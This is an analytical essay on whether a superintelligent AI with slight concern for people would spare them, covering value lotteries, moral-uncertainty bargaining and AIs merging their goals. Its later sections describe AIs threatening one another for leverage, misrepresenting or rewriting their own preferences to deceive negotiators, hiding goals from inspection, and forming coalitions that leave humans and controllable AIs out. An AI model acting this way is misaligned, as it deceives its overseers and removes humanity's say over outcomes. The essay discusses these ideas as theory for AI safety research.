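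In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Soares and Yudkowsky list several ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish that fits within a small energy budget, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They offer these as illustrations rather than forecasts. They also expect an AI's preferences to distort one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably remove the parasites that eat other animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them.

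Christiano thought this made kindness sound much more delicate than it is. If we tried to help some creatures and they hated the proposal, we would try something else. We could notice that they didn't want to die without a complete theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant added that anyone worried about getting it wrong can leave the creatures alone.

Soares replied that the trouble might come gradually. People don't have very consistent preferences, so they might approve every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Teenagers with enough power might commit themselves permanently to a bad philosophy. He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that if we met a young alien species, we would want to teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. Oliver Habryka, who joined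 the exchange, expected that on reflection he would stop giving special consideration to minds that already exist, and he thought an AI might prefer to create better ones. Christiano doubted that people given enough time to think would lose 99% of their kindness towards those already alive.

Christiano makes the stronger argument about killing. An AI that consulted people at all would quickly learn that they object to dying, and it wouldn't need subtle philosophy to avoid killing them. His answer is weaker for slow changes that people accept one at a time. Soares himself ended the discussion somewhat more inclined to think that such an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

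### Competing wishes about the same people

An AI that cares slightly about people's wishes may also have other slight preferences about people. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of a desire to enjoy its enemies' suffering or to exercise arbitrary power. Christiano replied that he was arguing only against the idea that an AI would be indifferent enough to use people for their atoms. He thought it quite plausible that an AI would want something for people that they wouldn't want for themselves.

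The threshold can't settle this. Suppose the AI gives a weight of 10⁻¹² to people living as they choose and 2 × 10⁻¹² to keeping them as obedient pets. Either would take almost nothing away from the AI's other goals, but it will choose the pets because that weight is twice as large. It would make the same choice if both weights were a million times larger. The AI could let the original people live as they choose and create a second population to keep as pets, but that helps only if its preferences don't concern the original people in particular, and the second population would still be pets.

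Another commenter compared people to a flower that you care about a millionth as much as everything else. You would still pave it over if you preferred a car park on that spot, rather than elsewhere, by more than a millionth. Even a very slight fondness for the flower is enough to move the car park if it would be just as good two metres to the left, but the fondness has to outweigh the car park's whole value if no other site is suitable. Earth's atoms and sunlight have close substitutes all over the universe, which favours sparing people. But for the first few months, the AI has no substitute for Earth as a starting place, with factories and oceans ready to use. And if the AI wants Earth in particular, perhaps as a giant data centre, the emptiness of the rest of the universe doesn't help.

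### The premises each side needs

The conclusion that a trillionth of concern would save people depends on several assumptions, which are compatible but must all hold. The concern must be a fraction of the AI's total utility rather than a fixed number of stars, a little energy must satisfy it, and what the AI cares about must be close enough to what people actually want. Protecting people must delay a patient AI by no more than about two days, or else the concern must be larger. No rival, and no stronger wish about the same people, can interfere.

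The pessimists need only one to fail, which gives them an advantage regardless of how small a trillionth is, but the failure has to kill people or ruin their lives. To show that death is nearly certain, they also have to show that AIs almost never care about existing people in even a roughly suitable way, and that nobody else would give up resources to keep them alive. Soares gave reasons to doubt that training would naturally produce kindness, but these don't rule it out at odds of a hundred to one.

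Someone whose utility function is part of an AI's aggregated objective is in a stronger position than humanity is in this dispute. If the designers recorded what that person wants correctly, the AI's objective already includes it. With equal weights among eight billion people, each person's weight is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than a hundred times a trillionth. If everyone else wanted all the Sun's energy for a single shared project and valued every watt equally, the AI would still give this person 100 watts, because their weight is about 500 trillion times the fraction of the Sun's output that 100 watts represents. It wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight for them alone, but it would for four people who each wanted that more than anything else.

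## Comparing the result with a small chance of deciding everything

Most wishes do take something from other people, so people with such wishes need another way to judge what an AI might give them. In *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, Dai compared what a singleton would give each person with a lottery. If a singleton can't find a good way to combine everyone's values, it can pick one person at random and carry out that person's wishes in full. Taking five billion as a round figure for the number of people, each would have a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the universe. Dai argued that a singleton should be worth at least this much to everyone, because it would abandon the lottery only for something better.

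### The lottery and the equal share

Suppose there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars. An equal share is 8 × 10¹⁰ stars, which is also the average number a person would get from the lottery. Someone to whom every star is worth the same has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if extra stars lose value, the certain share is better. For a utility function u with u(0) = 0 and diminishing returns,

u(R/n) ≥ u(R)/n,

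where R is the total and n the number of people. With square-root utility, the equal share is √n times as good as the lottery ticket, or about 71,000 times for five billion people.

Some people would still prefer a small chance of deciding everything. Dai's paperclip-maker, which needed 60% of the accessible universe, would gain nothing from an equal share. A singleton could help people with smaller all-or-nothing ambitions by letting them gamble their shares with each other. For example, a million people who each needed a million equal shares could pool their shares and draw lots for the total.

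If Ben's 0.3 were his chance of winning the whole plot from the Ann and Ben example, rather than his weight in the sum, his expected utility would be 0.3. He did better than that under the weighted sum when half the plot was worth 0.8 to him, because he got half, but worse when half was worth 0.5, because he got nothing. So an AI that maximises a weighted sum can leave people with less expected utility than the lottery would.

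The floor can also be lower than the formula gives, because the formula counts losing as zero. Someone else almost always wins, and that person might want to hurt people. If one person in a million would use the power to torture everyone else, the chance that such a person wins is 5,000 times any given person's chance of winning.

### A choice between two projects

Dai used the lottery to ask whether people should concentrate on an unlikely singleton. An egoist thinks there is a 1% chance of a singleton, and values a singleton as much as a one-in-five-billion chance of controlling the universe. Without a singleton, the egoist gets a five-billionth of the solar system and doesn't care what happens to the rest of the universe. Project A raises the chance of a singleton from 1% to 1.001%. Project B makes the egoist a million times richer if there is no singleton, giving them one five-thousandth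 of the solar system. The egoist can work on only one of them.

The resource in the example is negentropy, roughly the usable order that living things and computers need to run. Dai put it at 10⁷⁷ bits for the solar system and 10¹²⁰ for the universe. The egoist thinks there is a 99% chance that their utility is the logarithm of the negentropy they control, and a 1% chance that it is the square root.

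We can use base-10 logarithms and assume that anyone who loses the lottery is left with one bit, whose logarithm is zero. On the logarithmic view, the egoist's share of the solar system is worth 67.3 under Project A and 73.3 under Project B. The lottery ticket is worth only 120 divided by five billion, so Project B is clearly better.

On the square-root view, controlling the universe is worth 10⁶⁰ and the ticket is worth 2 × 10⁵⁰. Raising the chance of a singleton by 0.001 percentage points is therefore worth 2 × 10⁴⁵, far more than Project B's extra wealth, which is worth about 4.4 × 10³⁶.

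| Utility function | Project A | Project B | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 66.6 | 72.6 | B, by 5.9 |
| Square root | 2.002 × 10⁴⁸ | 2.000 × 10⁴⁸ | A, by 2 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 99% logarithm, 1% square root | 2.002 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.000 × 10⁴⁶ | A, by 2 × 10⁴³ |

The egoist's 1% credence in the square root determines the choice. Dai correctly wrote that the egoist could have much less confidence in it and still choose Project A. By these figures, a credence of 10⁻⁴⁴ would be enough.

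Dai also wrote that Project A would still win if its chance of success were 10⁻³⁰ instead of 0.00001. That doesn't follow from the figures in the post. On the square-root view, the two projects are equally good when Project A adds

4.4 × 10³⁶ / (2 × 10⁵⁰) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

to the chance of a singleton. At 10⁻³⁰, Project A would be worth 2 × 10²⁰ and Project B still 4.4 × 10³⁶. Both utility functions would then favour Project B, so no division of credence between them could rescue Project A. Assuming that the singleton divides everything equally lowers the break-even point to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still far above 10⁻³⁰. The claim would be true if Project B's extra wealth counted only on the logarithmic view, and that may be how the mistake arose. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, since 0.00001 is well above the break-even point.

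On the logarithmic view, a floor can also be worth very little. The lottery ticket is worth 0.000000024, whereas an ordinary share of the solar system is worth 67.3. An egoist who was sure of this view would therefore do almost anything to prevent a singleton that drew lots. They would welcome one that divided the universe equally, which would be worth 110.3 to them.

### Whether a singleton would do this

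Several readers of *Value uncertainty and the singleton scenario* found the lottery absurd. One thought it very strange to say that "one big organism" might have a small chance of being you, and expected a singleton to be a powerful world government. Dai replied that nobody has to become the organism, which only has to be worth at least as much to you as that small chance, because if it couldn't merge everyone's values, it could act on those of one person chosen at random. The reader answered that governments don't give their resources to a random citizen or try to merge everyone's values. Another objection was that a world government would be far from all-powerful for a long time, so selection and self-organisation would shape much of what happened, whatever the government wanted.

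Another commenter argued that most of Project A's value came from the hope of becoming dictator of the universe, and would disappear once we accepted that no government would hold such a lottery. Dai replied that a singleton wouldn't hold the lottery because it had something better to offer, such as an equal share for everyone.

This answer works only for a singleton that wants to treat everybody fairly. A singleton that cares about its builders, or about paperclips, also prefers some outcome to the lottery, but other people have no reason to expect that outcome to be as good for them as a lottery ticket. Even a singleton that gives everyone equal weight can leave some people worse off than a lottery would. In the earlier example where 60% of people wanted all the galaxies put to one use, a lottery would have given the other 40% a 40% chance of getting their way, while the weighted sum gave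 them no chance. A fair singleton could therefore meet the floor, but the floor is a poor prediction of what an actual singleton would do.

In Dai's choice between the projects, though, the egoist can prefer Project A without expecting the singleton to be fair. Suppose an unfair singleton would have zero value to the egoist, rather than negative value. On the square-root view, Project A is still better if the chance that the singleton will be fair is more than about one in 450 million. The objection that governments don't behave this way therefore changes the answer only if it is almost certainly right. It matters much more to someone who wants to know what they will get, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of fairness makes the floor a thousand times lower.

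The same commenter also complained that Dai had given no value to other people's lives in the future without a singleton. Dai replied that Project A would still be the better choice even if an egoist valued the rest of the universe at a billion times their own life. This holds on the square-root view, where a billion times the egoist's ordinary share is worth 4.5 × 10⁴². Project A lowers the chance of having it by 0.00001, which is a loss of 4.5 × 10³⁷. The gain is about 40 million times as large. The commenter wasn't persuaded and said the calculation only obscured bizarre assumptions.

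One reader thought Dai had been too generous to Project A, even though Dai meant to favour Project B. The reader was almost certain that their own selfish utility grew no faster than logarithmically, and perhaps had an upper limit. They thought someone like them should take the possibility of not really being an egoist at least as seriously as the possibility of having square-root utility.

### How the scale decides the answer

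The 1% wins because the square root of 10¹²⁰ is 10⁶⁰, while its logarithm is 120. But the two functions aren't on a common scale, so these numbers don't show that more is at stake on the square-root view. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, which uses "choice-worthiness" for how strongly a moral theory favours an option, accepts that the expected value is undefined unless we can compare the theories quantitatively.

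One of Dai's readers suggested measuring each project by the fraction of achievable utility it brings, and pointed out that this would shrink the square-root figures far more than the logarithmic ones. If controlling the whole universe is worth 1 on both views, Project B's advantage on the logarithmic view is about 0.05, and Project A's advantage on the square-root view is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 99% credence in the logarithmic view and 1% in the square-root view, Project B's expected advantage is more than 10¹⁵ times Project A's.

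But we could set the scale so that one more bit has the same value on both views to someone with a five-billionth of the solar system. Project A then wins again, by a factor of more than 600 million. Each scale is easy to defend, and they favor opposite projects by enormous margins, so we can't conclude from Dai's example that we should concentrate on the singleton without first choosing a scale.

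Toby Ord, who had been working on moral uncertainty with Bostrom, said that the two of them would simply multiply out the numbers in this case. He thought negentropy was unlikely to be good in itself but was more like money, and that uncertainty about how much one values money is ordinary uncertainty about facts. That would solve the problem of scale if the two functions were rival estimates of, say, how much happiness a given amount of negentropy would produce, because both could then be measured in happiness. Dai replied that what people do with negentropy depends on what they value, so this wouldn't help an egoist who was unsure what to want.

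### The moral parliament

Dai contrasted the expected-utility answer with the parliamentary method that Bostrom (2009) had described in *Moral uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. The delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being chosen, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, which avoids occasionally acting on something nearly all the delegates oppose. In Bostrom's example, a person who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

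In Dai's example, the logarithmic view has 99 votes and the square-root view has one, so the parliament chooses Project B. Ord objected that the square-root delegate cares so much about this decision that it would trade away its influence over many future ones to win it.

We can estimate the terms of such a trade by supposing that future decisions matter as much to the logarithmic delegates as this one. If they let Project A win, they lose 99% of what is at stake, because they already expected to lose 1% of the time. They regain 1% of the stakes with each future vote the square-root delegate gives up, so that delegate would have to give up 99 votes. Dai replied that the example assumed a single decision, and that with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ the square-root delegate would have too little to offer anyway. By the same estimate, that delegate would then have to give up about ten billion votes,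 although the expected-utility calculation would still favour Project A.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) developed Bostrom's idea and called the method "proportional chances voting". They pointed out that it resembles random dictatorship, since drawing one ballot at random would give the same chances. However, the delegates bargain before they vote, so the ballot drawn may name a compromise instead of anyone's first choice.

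A parliament may be reluctant to find out which theory is right. One of Dai's readers pointed out that no delegate can expect new evidence to increase its votes on average, since the present votes already reflect how likely each result is. Suppose the egoist could run a test to find out which utility function was correct. The 99 logarithmic delegates already have the power to choose Project B, and they would vote against the test because it has a 1% chance of taking that power away. To solve this, the reader suggested having each delegate make predictions as if its own theory were true, so that every delegate would expect the test to prove it right.

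### Bargaining from the lottery

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied Nash's bargaining rule to moral theories, weighting each theory by its probability. One disagreement point they considered was the result of random dictatorship. If an AI's designers applied the rule to people, with the lottery as the disagreement point, everyone would get at least as much expected utility as the lottery would give them, and any compromise would have to improve on the lottery.

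The lottery is worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.3 to Ben. If half the plot is worth 0.8 to each of them, both gain from an even split. If half is worth 0.5, an even split would leave Ann worse off than the lottery, and a 70 to 30 split would only match what the lottery already gave them.

Nash's rule also leads back to the lottery if there are two options and the disagreement point gives each side its worst result. Let p be the first side's weight and λ the chance that it gets its way. The rule chooses λ to maximise

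λᵖ(1 − λ)^(1−p),

and the maximum is at λ = p. Applied to Dai's example, this gives Project B a 99% chance and Project A a 1% chance. As always with Nash's rule, the scale of the two utility functions makes no difference.

If there is a third option, the sides may do better than they would with a lottery. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two theories assigns 1 to its favourite option and 0 to the other theory's favourite, and both assign 0.7 to a compromise. If each theory has a probability between 30% and 70%, Nash's rule selects the compromise. Maximising expected value does too, as long as neither theory's scale is changed.

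Newberry and Ord thought that maximising expected value leads to extreme choices too readily. They wanted a parliament to be able to pick compromises that no weighted sum would select, such as one worth 0.45 under each theory. But a coin toss between the extremes would have an expected value of 0.5 under each theory, so it would rank above the compromise under both if they rank risks by expected utility. Choosing the compromise would then be the same mistake as building a car park on Ann and Ben's plot when both would rather toss a coin for it.

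### Stopping small probabilities from taking over

Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when extreme stakes dominate a decision despite a tiny probability. Newberry and Ord describe a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Someone who thought this theory almost certainly false might still have to organise their life around it, because so many insects would be at risk. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, traces the problem to expected value theory, which also lets unlikely facts dominate a decision when the stakes are extreme.

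A commenter on Dai's post compared expected value to a mean and the parliament to a median. A mean reflects extreme possibilities, but a single extreme number can move it almost anywhere. Another commenter found fanaticism less worrying and offered a simpler case. One action is certain to be worth 1, and the other has a 0.1% chance of being worth a million and is otherwise worth nothing. The second has an expected value of 1,000, and the commenter thought it silly to choose the first. Dai agreed that choosing the second wasn't horrifying, but found it less intuitive with more extreme numbers. The simple case is more convincing than the choice between the projects partly because both actions are on one scale from the start.

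Newberry and Ord's parliament limits fanaticism because a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous. But this can make the parliament's preferences cyclic. If three equally likely theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a parliament choosing between two options at a time will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Deciding matters separately can also lead to a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Considering a whole lifetime of decisions together would avoid this, but nobody could work out the answer.

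They cite a result by Nick Beckstead that any way of handling uncertainty must sometimes be reckless about tiny chances, be too timid about them, or give circular preferences of this kind, which makes these problems hard to escape. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected value, though they didn't think the case was clear-cut.

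These arguments are about one person choosing between theories, so they apply only partly to an AI choosing between people. Nobody loses anything if the egoist ignores the square-root function and it turns out to be false, but if an AI ignores Ben, he loses his football pitch whether or not Ann had more of the weight. Giving each side a chance in proportion to its weight is therefore easier to justify for people than for theories, even though the formula is the same.

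## Finding where the weights come from when AIs merge

Until now a designer has chosen the weights. When AIs merge voluntarily, any of them can refuse, so an AI's weight depends on what it could get without the others.

Scott Alexander called this kind of merger a values handshake, in a passage that *values handshakes* reproduces. An AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. If they fight, both have to spend resources on weapons, and each might lose everything. The winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might do something desperate, such as destroying the universe by triggering a collapse of the vacuum. Fighting is also pointless if both can predict who would win. If they agree that the Earth AI has a 60% chance of winning, they could replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips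 and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. A treaty dividing the universe would also prevent the war, but a merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading, and would present a united front to outsiders.

The terms of a merger depend on how much a war would destroy, as well as on each side's chance of winning. Suppose a war over 100 stars would destroy 20 of them. The Earth AI expects 48 stars from fighting, which is 60% of the remaining 80, and the Andromeda AI expects 32. Merging saves 20 stars, and the Nash rule with equal weights splits these evenly, so they get 58 and 42. Secure resources also affect the terms. If the Andromeda AI held 50 stars that nobody could take from it, it would refuse any merger worth less than 50 stars to it, whatever its chances in a war over the rest.

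A side can also gain weight by being able to threaten the other. In a forum discussion of mergers between an AI that serves humanity and a paperclip-maker, one participant argued that the merged AI will give paperclips more weight if the paperclip-maker has a button that can destroy half of the other side's utility. The participant proposed that if a war would destroy X, the side able to win it should spend X/2 on the other side's goal. Suppose humanity's AI has 100 stars and the paperclip-maker has none. The button threatens 50 stars, so the paperclip-maker gets 25 instead of the nothing it would get without the button.

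Another participant objected that this gives the paperclip-maker a reason to build a bigger button, which could start an arms race. The first replied that the AIs would predict the result of the race and bargain based on that prediction instead of racing. That would avoid the waste of a race, but it would still reward an AI for the damage it could have learned to do.

### People with no AI acting for them

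If weights come from bargaining power, a person with no AI, nothing an AI needs and no means of doing harm has no weight of their own. Their wishes count only if one of the merging AIs cares about them, and their weight is then the weight that AI gives them multiplied by the AI's own weight in the merger. Suppose an AI that values eight billion people equally gets a tenth of the weight in a merger. Each person's weight falls from 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹, as long as the scales stay the same.

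The economist Robin Hanson has compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in, and has argued for relying on laws more than on the robots' values. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai answered that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people would be relying on laws that the AIs had no use for. A commenter compared humans' position to that of the peoples colonised by European powers. Those powers fought each other constantly but still divided Africa among themselves, often excluding their local allies.

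Having an AI might not be enough to get a person's values counted in the merger. Dai pointed out that an AI which lets people shut it down or change it seems unable to merge with one that doesn't. So an AI that stays under its owner's control could be left out of the coalition that decides what happens.

A group building an AI for its members could give them all a better starting position. One forum proposal would create an AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and schedule a lottery to decide which AI takes control. Until the lottery, the AIs would negotiate, each using its chance of winning as bargaining power. A critic replied that people who had worked hard for power would never accept equal chances. The proposer answered that the method also works with unequal chances, but then it no longer protects the weak.

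Uncertainty about who is strongest could protect the weaker side's values. In the short story *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), two superintelligences in different star systems can't yet communicate, and neither knows which of them is stronger. Each agrees that if it turns out to be the stronger one, it will protect the other's values as long as this isn't too inconvenient. People would find it hard to join such an agreement, because an AI that has already overtaken them has little reason to fear being the weaker side.

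### Why two rational AIs may refuse to merge

Bargaining may settle what each AI should get, but maximizing a weighted sum of their values can't always produce that outcome. Suppose the Earth AI and the Andromeda AI each value every unit of their own product equally, and both products are equally easy to make. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged AI would make only paperclips rather than a 60–40 mix.

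In 2008 Dai pointed out the same problem with the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker. Their merged AI would pursue only the goal with the better chance of success, so if both knew beforehand which goal that was, the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Changing the weights could only change which AI refused. Each would want close to a 50% chance of success, but the merged AI would have no reason to toss a coin to choose between the goals. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by standard theory, and that a theory built for individuals might not suit groups.

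One reader thought a coin toss would solve the problem. Both AIs would hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build an AI with the winner's goal. The new AI can be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, because the coin has landed before it makes any decisions. The coin needn't be fair, since an AI with a 30% chance of getting its way without a merger should accept any coin that gives it a little more than a 30% chance of winning.

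The loser has a strong motive to break the agreement, though. A commenter gave the example of a country with a 90% chance of conquering its neighbour, in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die. But if nothing binds the stronger country, it will attack even if it loses the roll, which raises the neighbour's chance of defeat from 90% to 99%. AIs could avoid this by handing everything to a jointly monitored successor and shutting down before the toss, so the loser would have nothing to fight with.

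Uncertainty about facts can sometimes replace the coin. Suppose neither AI knows which of their products will take fewer resources to make, and both consider the two equally likely. A merged AI that gives them equal weight will make only the product that takes fewer resources. Beforehand, this is slightly better for both than dividing the stars, because each has an even chance of getting all of them, and gets them only when its own product takes fewer resources to make.

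### A recipe for any agreement

The coin toss is part of a more general recipe that a forum participant proposed for reaching any result that can't be improved for one AI without hurting another. It relies on Stuart Armstrong's theorem in *A fungibility theorem*, which covers cases where the AIs can choose between policies by lottery. As in the earlier bargaining examples, every result of this kind maximises some weighted sum, but other results may maximise the same sum, so the recipe has three steps.

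1. Choose weights and have the merged AI maximise the weighted sum. This is enough if the agreed result is the only one with the highest total.
2. If several results tie, break the tie in a fixed order. For example, the AI could maximise u₁ + u₂ and then, among the results that tie, maximise u₁.
3. If the agreed result lies in the middle of a flat stretch, where utility passes from one AI to the other at a constant rate, draw the merged AI's objective by lottery from those that the first two steps allow.

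When Ann and Ben each value half the plot at 0.8, the first step can select an even split. When they value half at 0.5 and have equal weights, every division scores the same, and the second step can give the whole plot to either of them. To give them expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the third step picks Ann's version with 70% probability. A commenter thought the second step was unnecessary, since any point on a flat stretch is a mixture of its two ends. The proposer wanted the second step for cases where the flat stretch runs smoothly into a curve, because no choice of weights then singles out the end.

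On a flat stretch, the parties are in effect bargaining over the odds in the lottery, which greatly helps weak parties. If Ben had only a thousandth of the bargaining power, a weight of 0.001 would get him none of the plot, but the lottery would give him a one-in-a-thousand chance at all of it.

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that a procedure can always choose a result of this kind without using the same weights each time. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose between a plan that gives them 4 units of utility each and one that gives Ann 1 and Ben 10. A weighted sum favours the even plan only if Ann has at least twice Ben's weight. If the uneven plan instead gives Ann 10 and Ben 1, Ben needs at least twice Ann's weight, so no fixed weights favour the even plan both times. But if both choices are going to come up, taking the uneven plan each time gives them 11 each instead of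 8. Fixed weights are therefore easier to defend for AIs that can plan for all their choices together than for AIs that can't foresee them.

### Weights that change with predictions

Dai's other example of a failed merger involves beliefs. Two AIs come across the alien safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would pay to try its guess, but a merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and try neither, so the two AIs would refuse to merge.

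The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what the merged AI should do instead. Before it acts, each party judges a plan by its own beliefs. If no other plan would be better for both, the plan maximises

w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂],

where E₁ is an expectation by the first party's beliefs and E₂ by the second's. By this standard, trying both guesses at the safe is worth at least 2.7 to each AI. Keeping the money is worth 2 to each, if each dollar would otherwise have bought something that only its owner wanted. The merged AI therefore tries both guesses, and neither AI has a reason to refuse.

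Each expectation is an average over everything the AI might observe, and the AI can decide separately what to do after each observation. If it observes o, it should maximise

w₁P₁(o)E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[u₂ | o],

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first party gave to o, and E₁[u₁ | o] is that party's expectation once it knows o. After a series of observations, P₁(o) is the probability of the whole series, given what the AI has done. Each party's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, presented this as a limit on Harsanyi's theorem, which yields fixed weights when the parties share the same beliefs.

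In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from sharing. If both weights start at 0.5, seeing red changes them to 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and sharing it scores 10. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because the colour of the cake makes no difference to its choice, except perhaps in breaking a tie.

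The same rule can turn a tiny weight into a large one. Suppose one party starts with a weight of 0.001 and assigns a probability of 0.9 to each event that occurs, while the other starts with 0.999 and assigns each event 0.1.

| Events so far | Small party's weight | Other party's weight | Small party's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0999 | 0.9% |
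| 2 | 0.00081 | 0.00999 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.000729 | 0.000999 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.0006561 | 0.0000999 | 87% |

Each event makes the small party's weight nine times larger relative to the other's. If both value every star equally, the small party would get nothing from a decision made after three events and everything from one made after four. Someone who started with one eight-billionth of the weight would overtake a single rival after 11 such events. But if the small party had instead assigned each event a probability of 0.1, four events would have cut its share of the total weight to about one in 6.5 million.

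Among billions of people, this would add little to the weight of someone with ordinary expectations. People who predict the same things keep the same weights relative to each other. The largest gains go to people who confidently predicted something hardly anyone else expected and were right, whether through insight or luck.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a simulated grid with two goals. The first party wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed the agent's moves always worked. The second party wanted it to reach the other goal and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. In a world where moves sometimes failed, the agent's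 first move failed. The first party had given this a probability of zero, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party would still expect at each step. In the first world, the second party remained hopeful until the agent turned, when its expectations fell sharply. They did this because a party that expects little more from the AI may want to end the arrangement, so the agreement needs to bind the loser, as with the coin toss.

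Shifting weights make sense for parties who would otherwise make the bet themselves, but a designer who wants to serve everyone doesn't have to offer it. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) required a group to respect unanimous preferences only in the limiting case of gambles on events whose probabilities everyone almost agrees about. They proved that this weaker requirement still leads to a weighted sum of utilities, without tying the group's beliefs to its members'. Such a group could decline Alice and Bob's bet. Both would be disappointed beforehand, but neither would lose their half of the cake because they were wrong about the camera.

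Critch's rule has limits even when the parties are willing to bet. It assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it from him, perhaps in exchange for some of her weight, before betting against him. The rule also doesn't set the starting weights. A merged AI can satisfy it while ignoring one party completely, so the parties still have to bargain over where to begin.

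### Objections to merging by bargaining

Merging is simplest for AIs that have explicit utility functions, but critics doubt that real AIs will have them. An AI's goals may be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can extract. One answer is that an AI might isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes and average that part's output with the output of the corresponding part of another AI's network. Another answer is that AIs could negotiate compromise values for a successor without writing down a formula for their own values.

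If merging favours simple, legible goals, people are at a disadvantage, because human goals are neither simple nor legible. Dai worried that people, or AIs acting for them, might simplify their values to join a winning coalition before they understood what they wanted. A more optimistic participant answered that most agents don't want their goals simplified, so they share an interest in agreeing not to compete this way.

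The parties may also lie. Someone who wants 6 units of something could program their AI to want 12, then "give up" 6 in return for concessions elsewhere. Inspecting the AI's code wouldn't expose this, because the AI really would want 12. An AI could do the same to itself. In one example, an AI demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. The claim starts as a lie, but the AI can rewrite itself to make it true. A jointly monitored construction process would then certify the new preference as genuine. Negotiators could try to work out each AI's original goals from records of its training. A critic of this idea expected AIs to get better at hiding their goals as fast as others got better at finding them.

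Military strength is hard to verify for a different reason, which is that an AI with a secret weapon may lose its advantage by revealing it. The other side could promise a larger share if an agreed inspection confirms the claim, but even mentioning the weapon reveals some information. One participant suggested that AIs that disagreed about their chances of winning could fight over 1% of the universe, or simulate the war, and apply the result to the rest. An AI that was relying on surprise might still prefer a full war.

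The hardest problem may be separating bargaining from extortion. The proposer of the three-step recipe thought so, and said that people had repeatedly failed to find a fair way to choose among the possible agreements. A natural test is to ask what an AI would do if it could gain nothing by threatening. A paperclip-maker that would mine Earth anyway gives up something real by sparing it, unlike one that would destroy Earth only to punish a refusal. But an AI that can rewrite its preferences could make itself want Earth destroyed, and so pass the test.

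The proposal that gives each person an AI partly remedies this. The designers would set a floor under each AI's utility function, equal to the utility it expects from the lottery. Each AI would then treat any outcome below the floor as no worse than the lottery, so other AIs couldn't gain concessions by threatening to make things terrible. That works inside a negotiation the designers control, but it wouldn't stop an AI outside the negotiation from carrying out the threat.

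## Counting the people who want the same thing

Most people in the examples so far wanted different things. When people want the same thing, an AI that adds their utilities also adds up their support for it. Suppose the AI spends g units on a shared aim, and each unit is worth vᵢ to person i. The aim then contributes

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) × g

to the AI's total. The sum in brackets is the aim's own weight, and it can be large even if every term in it is tiny.

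Suppose eight billion people with equal weights each value a unit spent on a shared aim, such as creating happy new civilisations, at one millionth of a unit spent on themselves. Nobody would fund the aim alone, because they would give up 1 to gain 0.000001. But an AI that adds up everyone's values counts a unit spent on the shared aim as 8 billion × 0.000001 = 8,000, compared with 1 for a unit spent on one person. If each additional unit is worth as much as the last, the AI spends everything on the shared aim.

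Everyone gains from this, even by selfish standards. Dividing R units equally would give each person R divided by eight billion. Spending R on the shared aim is worth R divided by one million to each of them, which is 8,000 times as much. The shared aim would be better for each supporter as long as there were more than a million of them.

The result changes when spending has diminishing returns. Suppose both kinds of spending have the same curvature, η, and the ratio of one millionth holds when equal amounts are spent on each. The shared aim then counts in the earlier formula as one extra person with 8,000 times the normal weight.

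| η | Part of all resources that goes to the shared aim |
|---|---|
| 0 | All of it |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 1 | One millionth |
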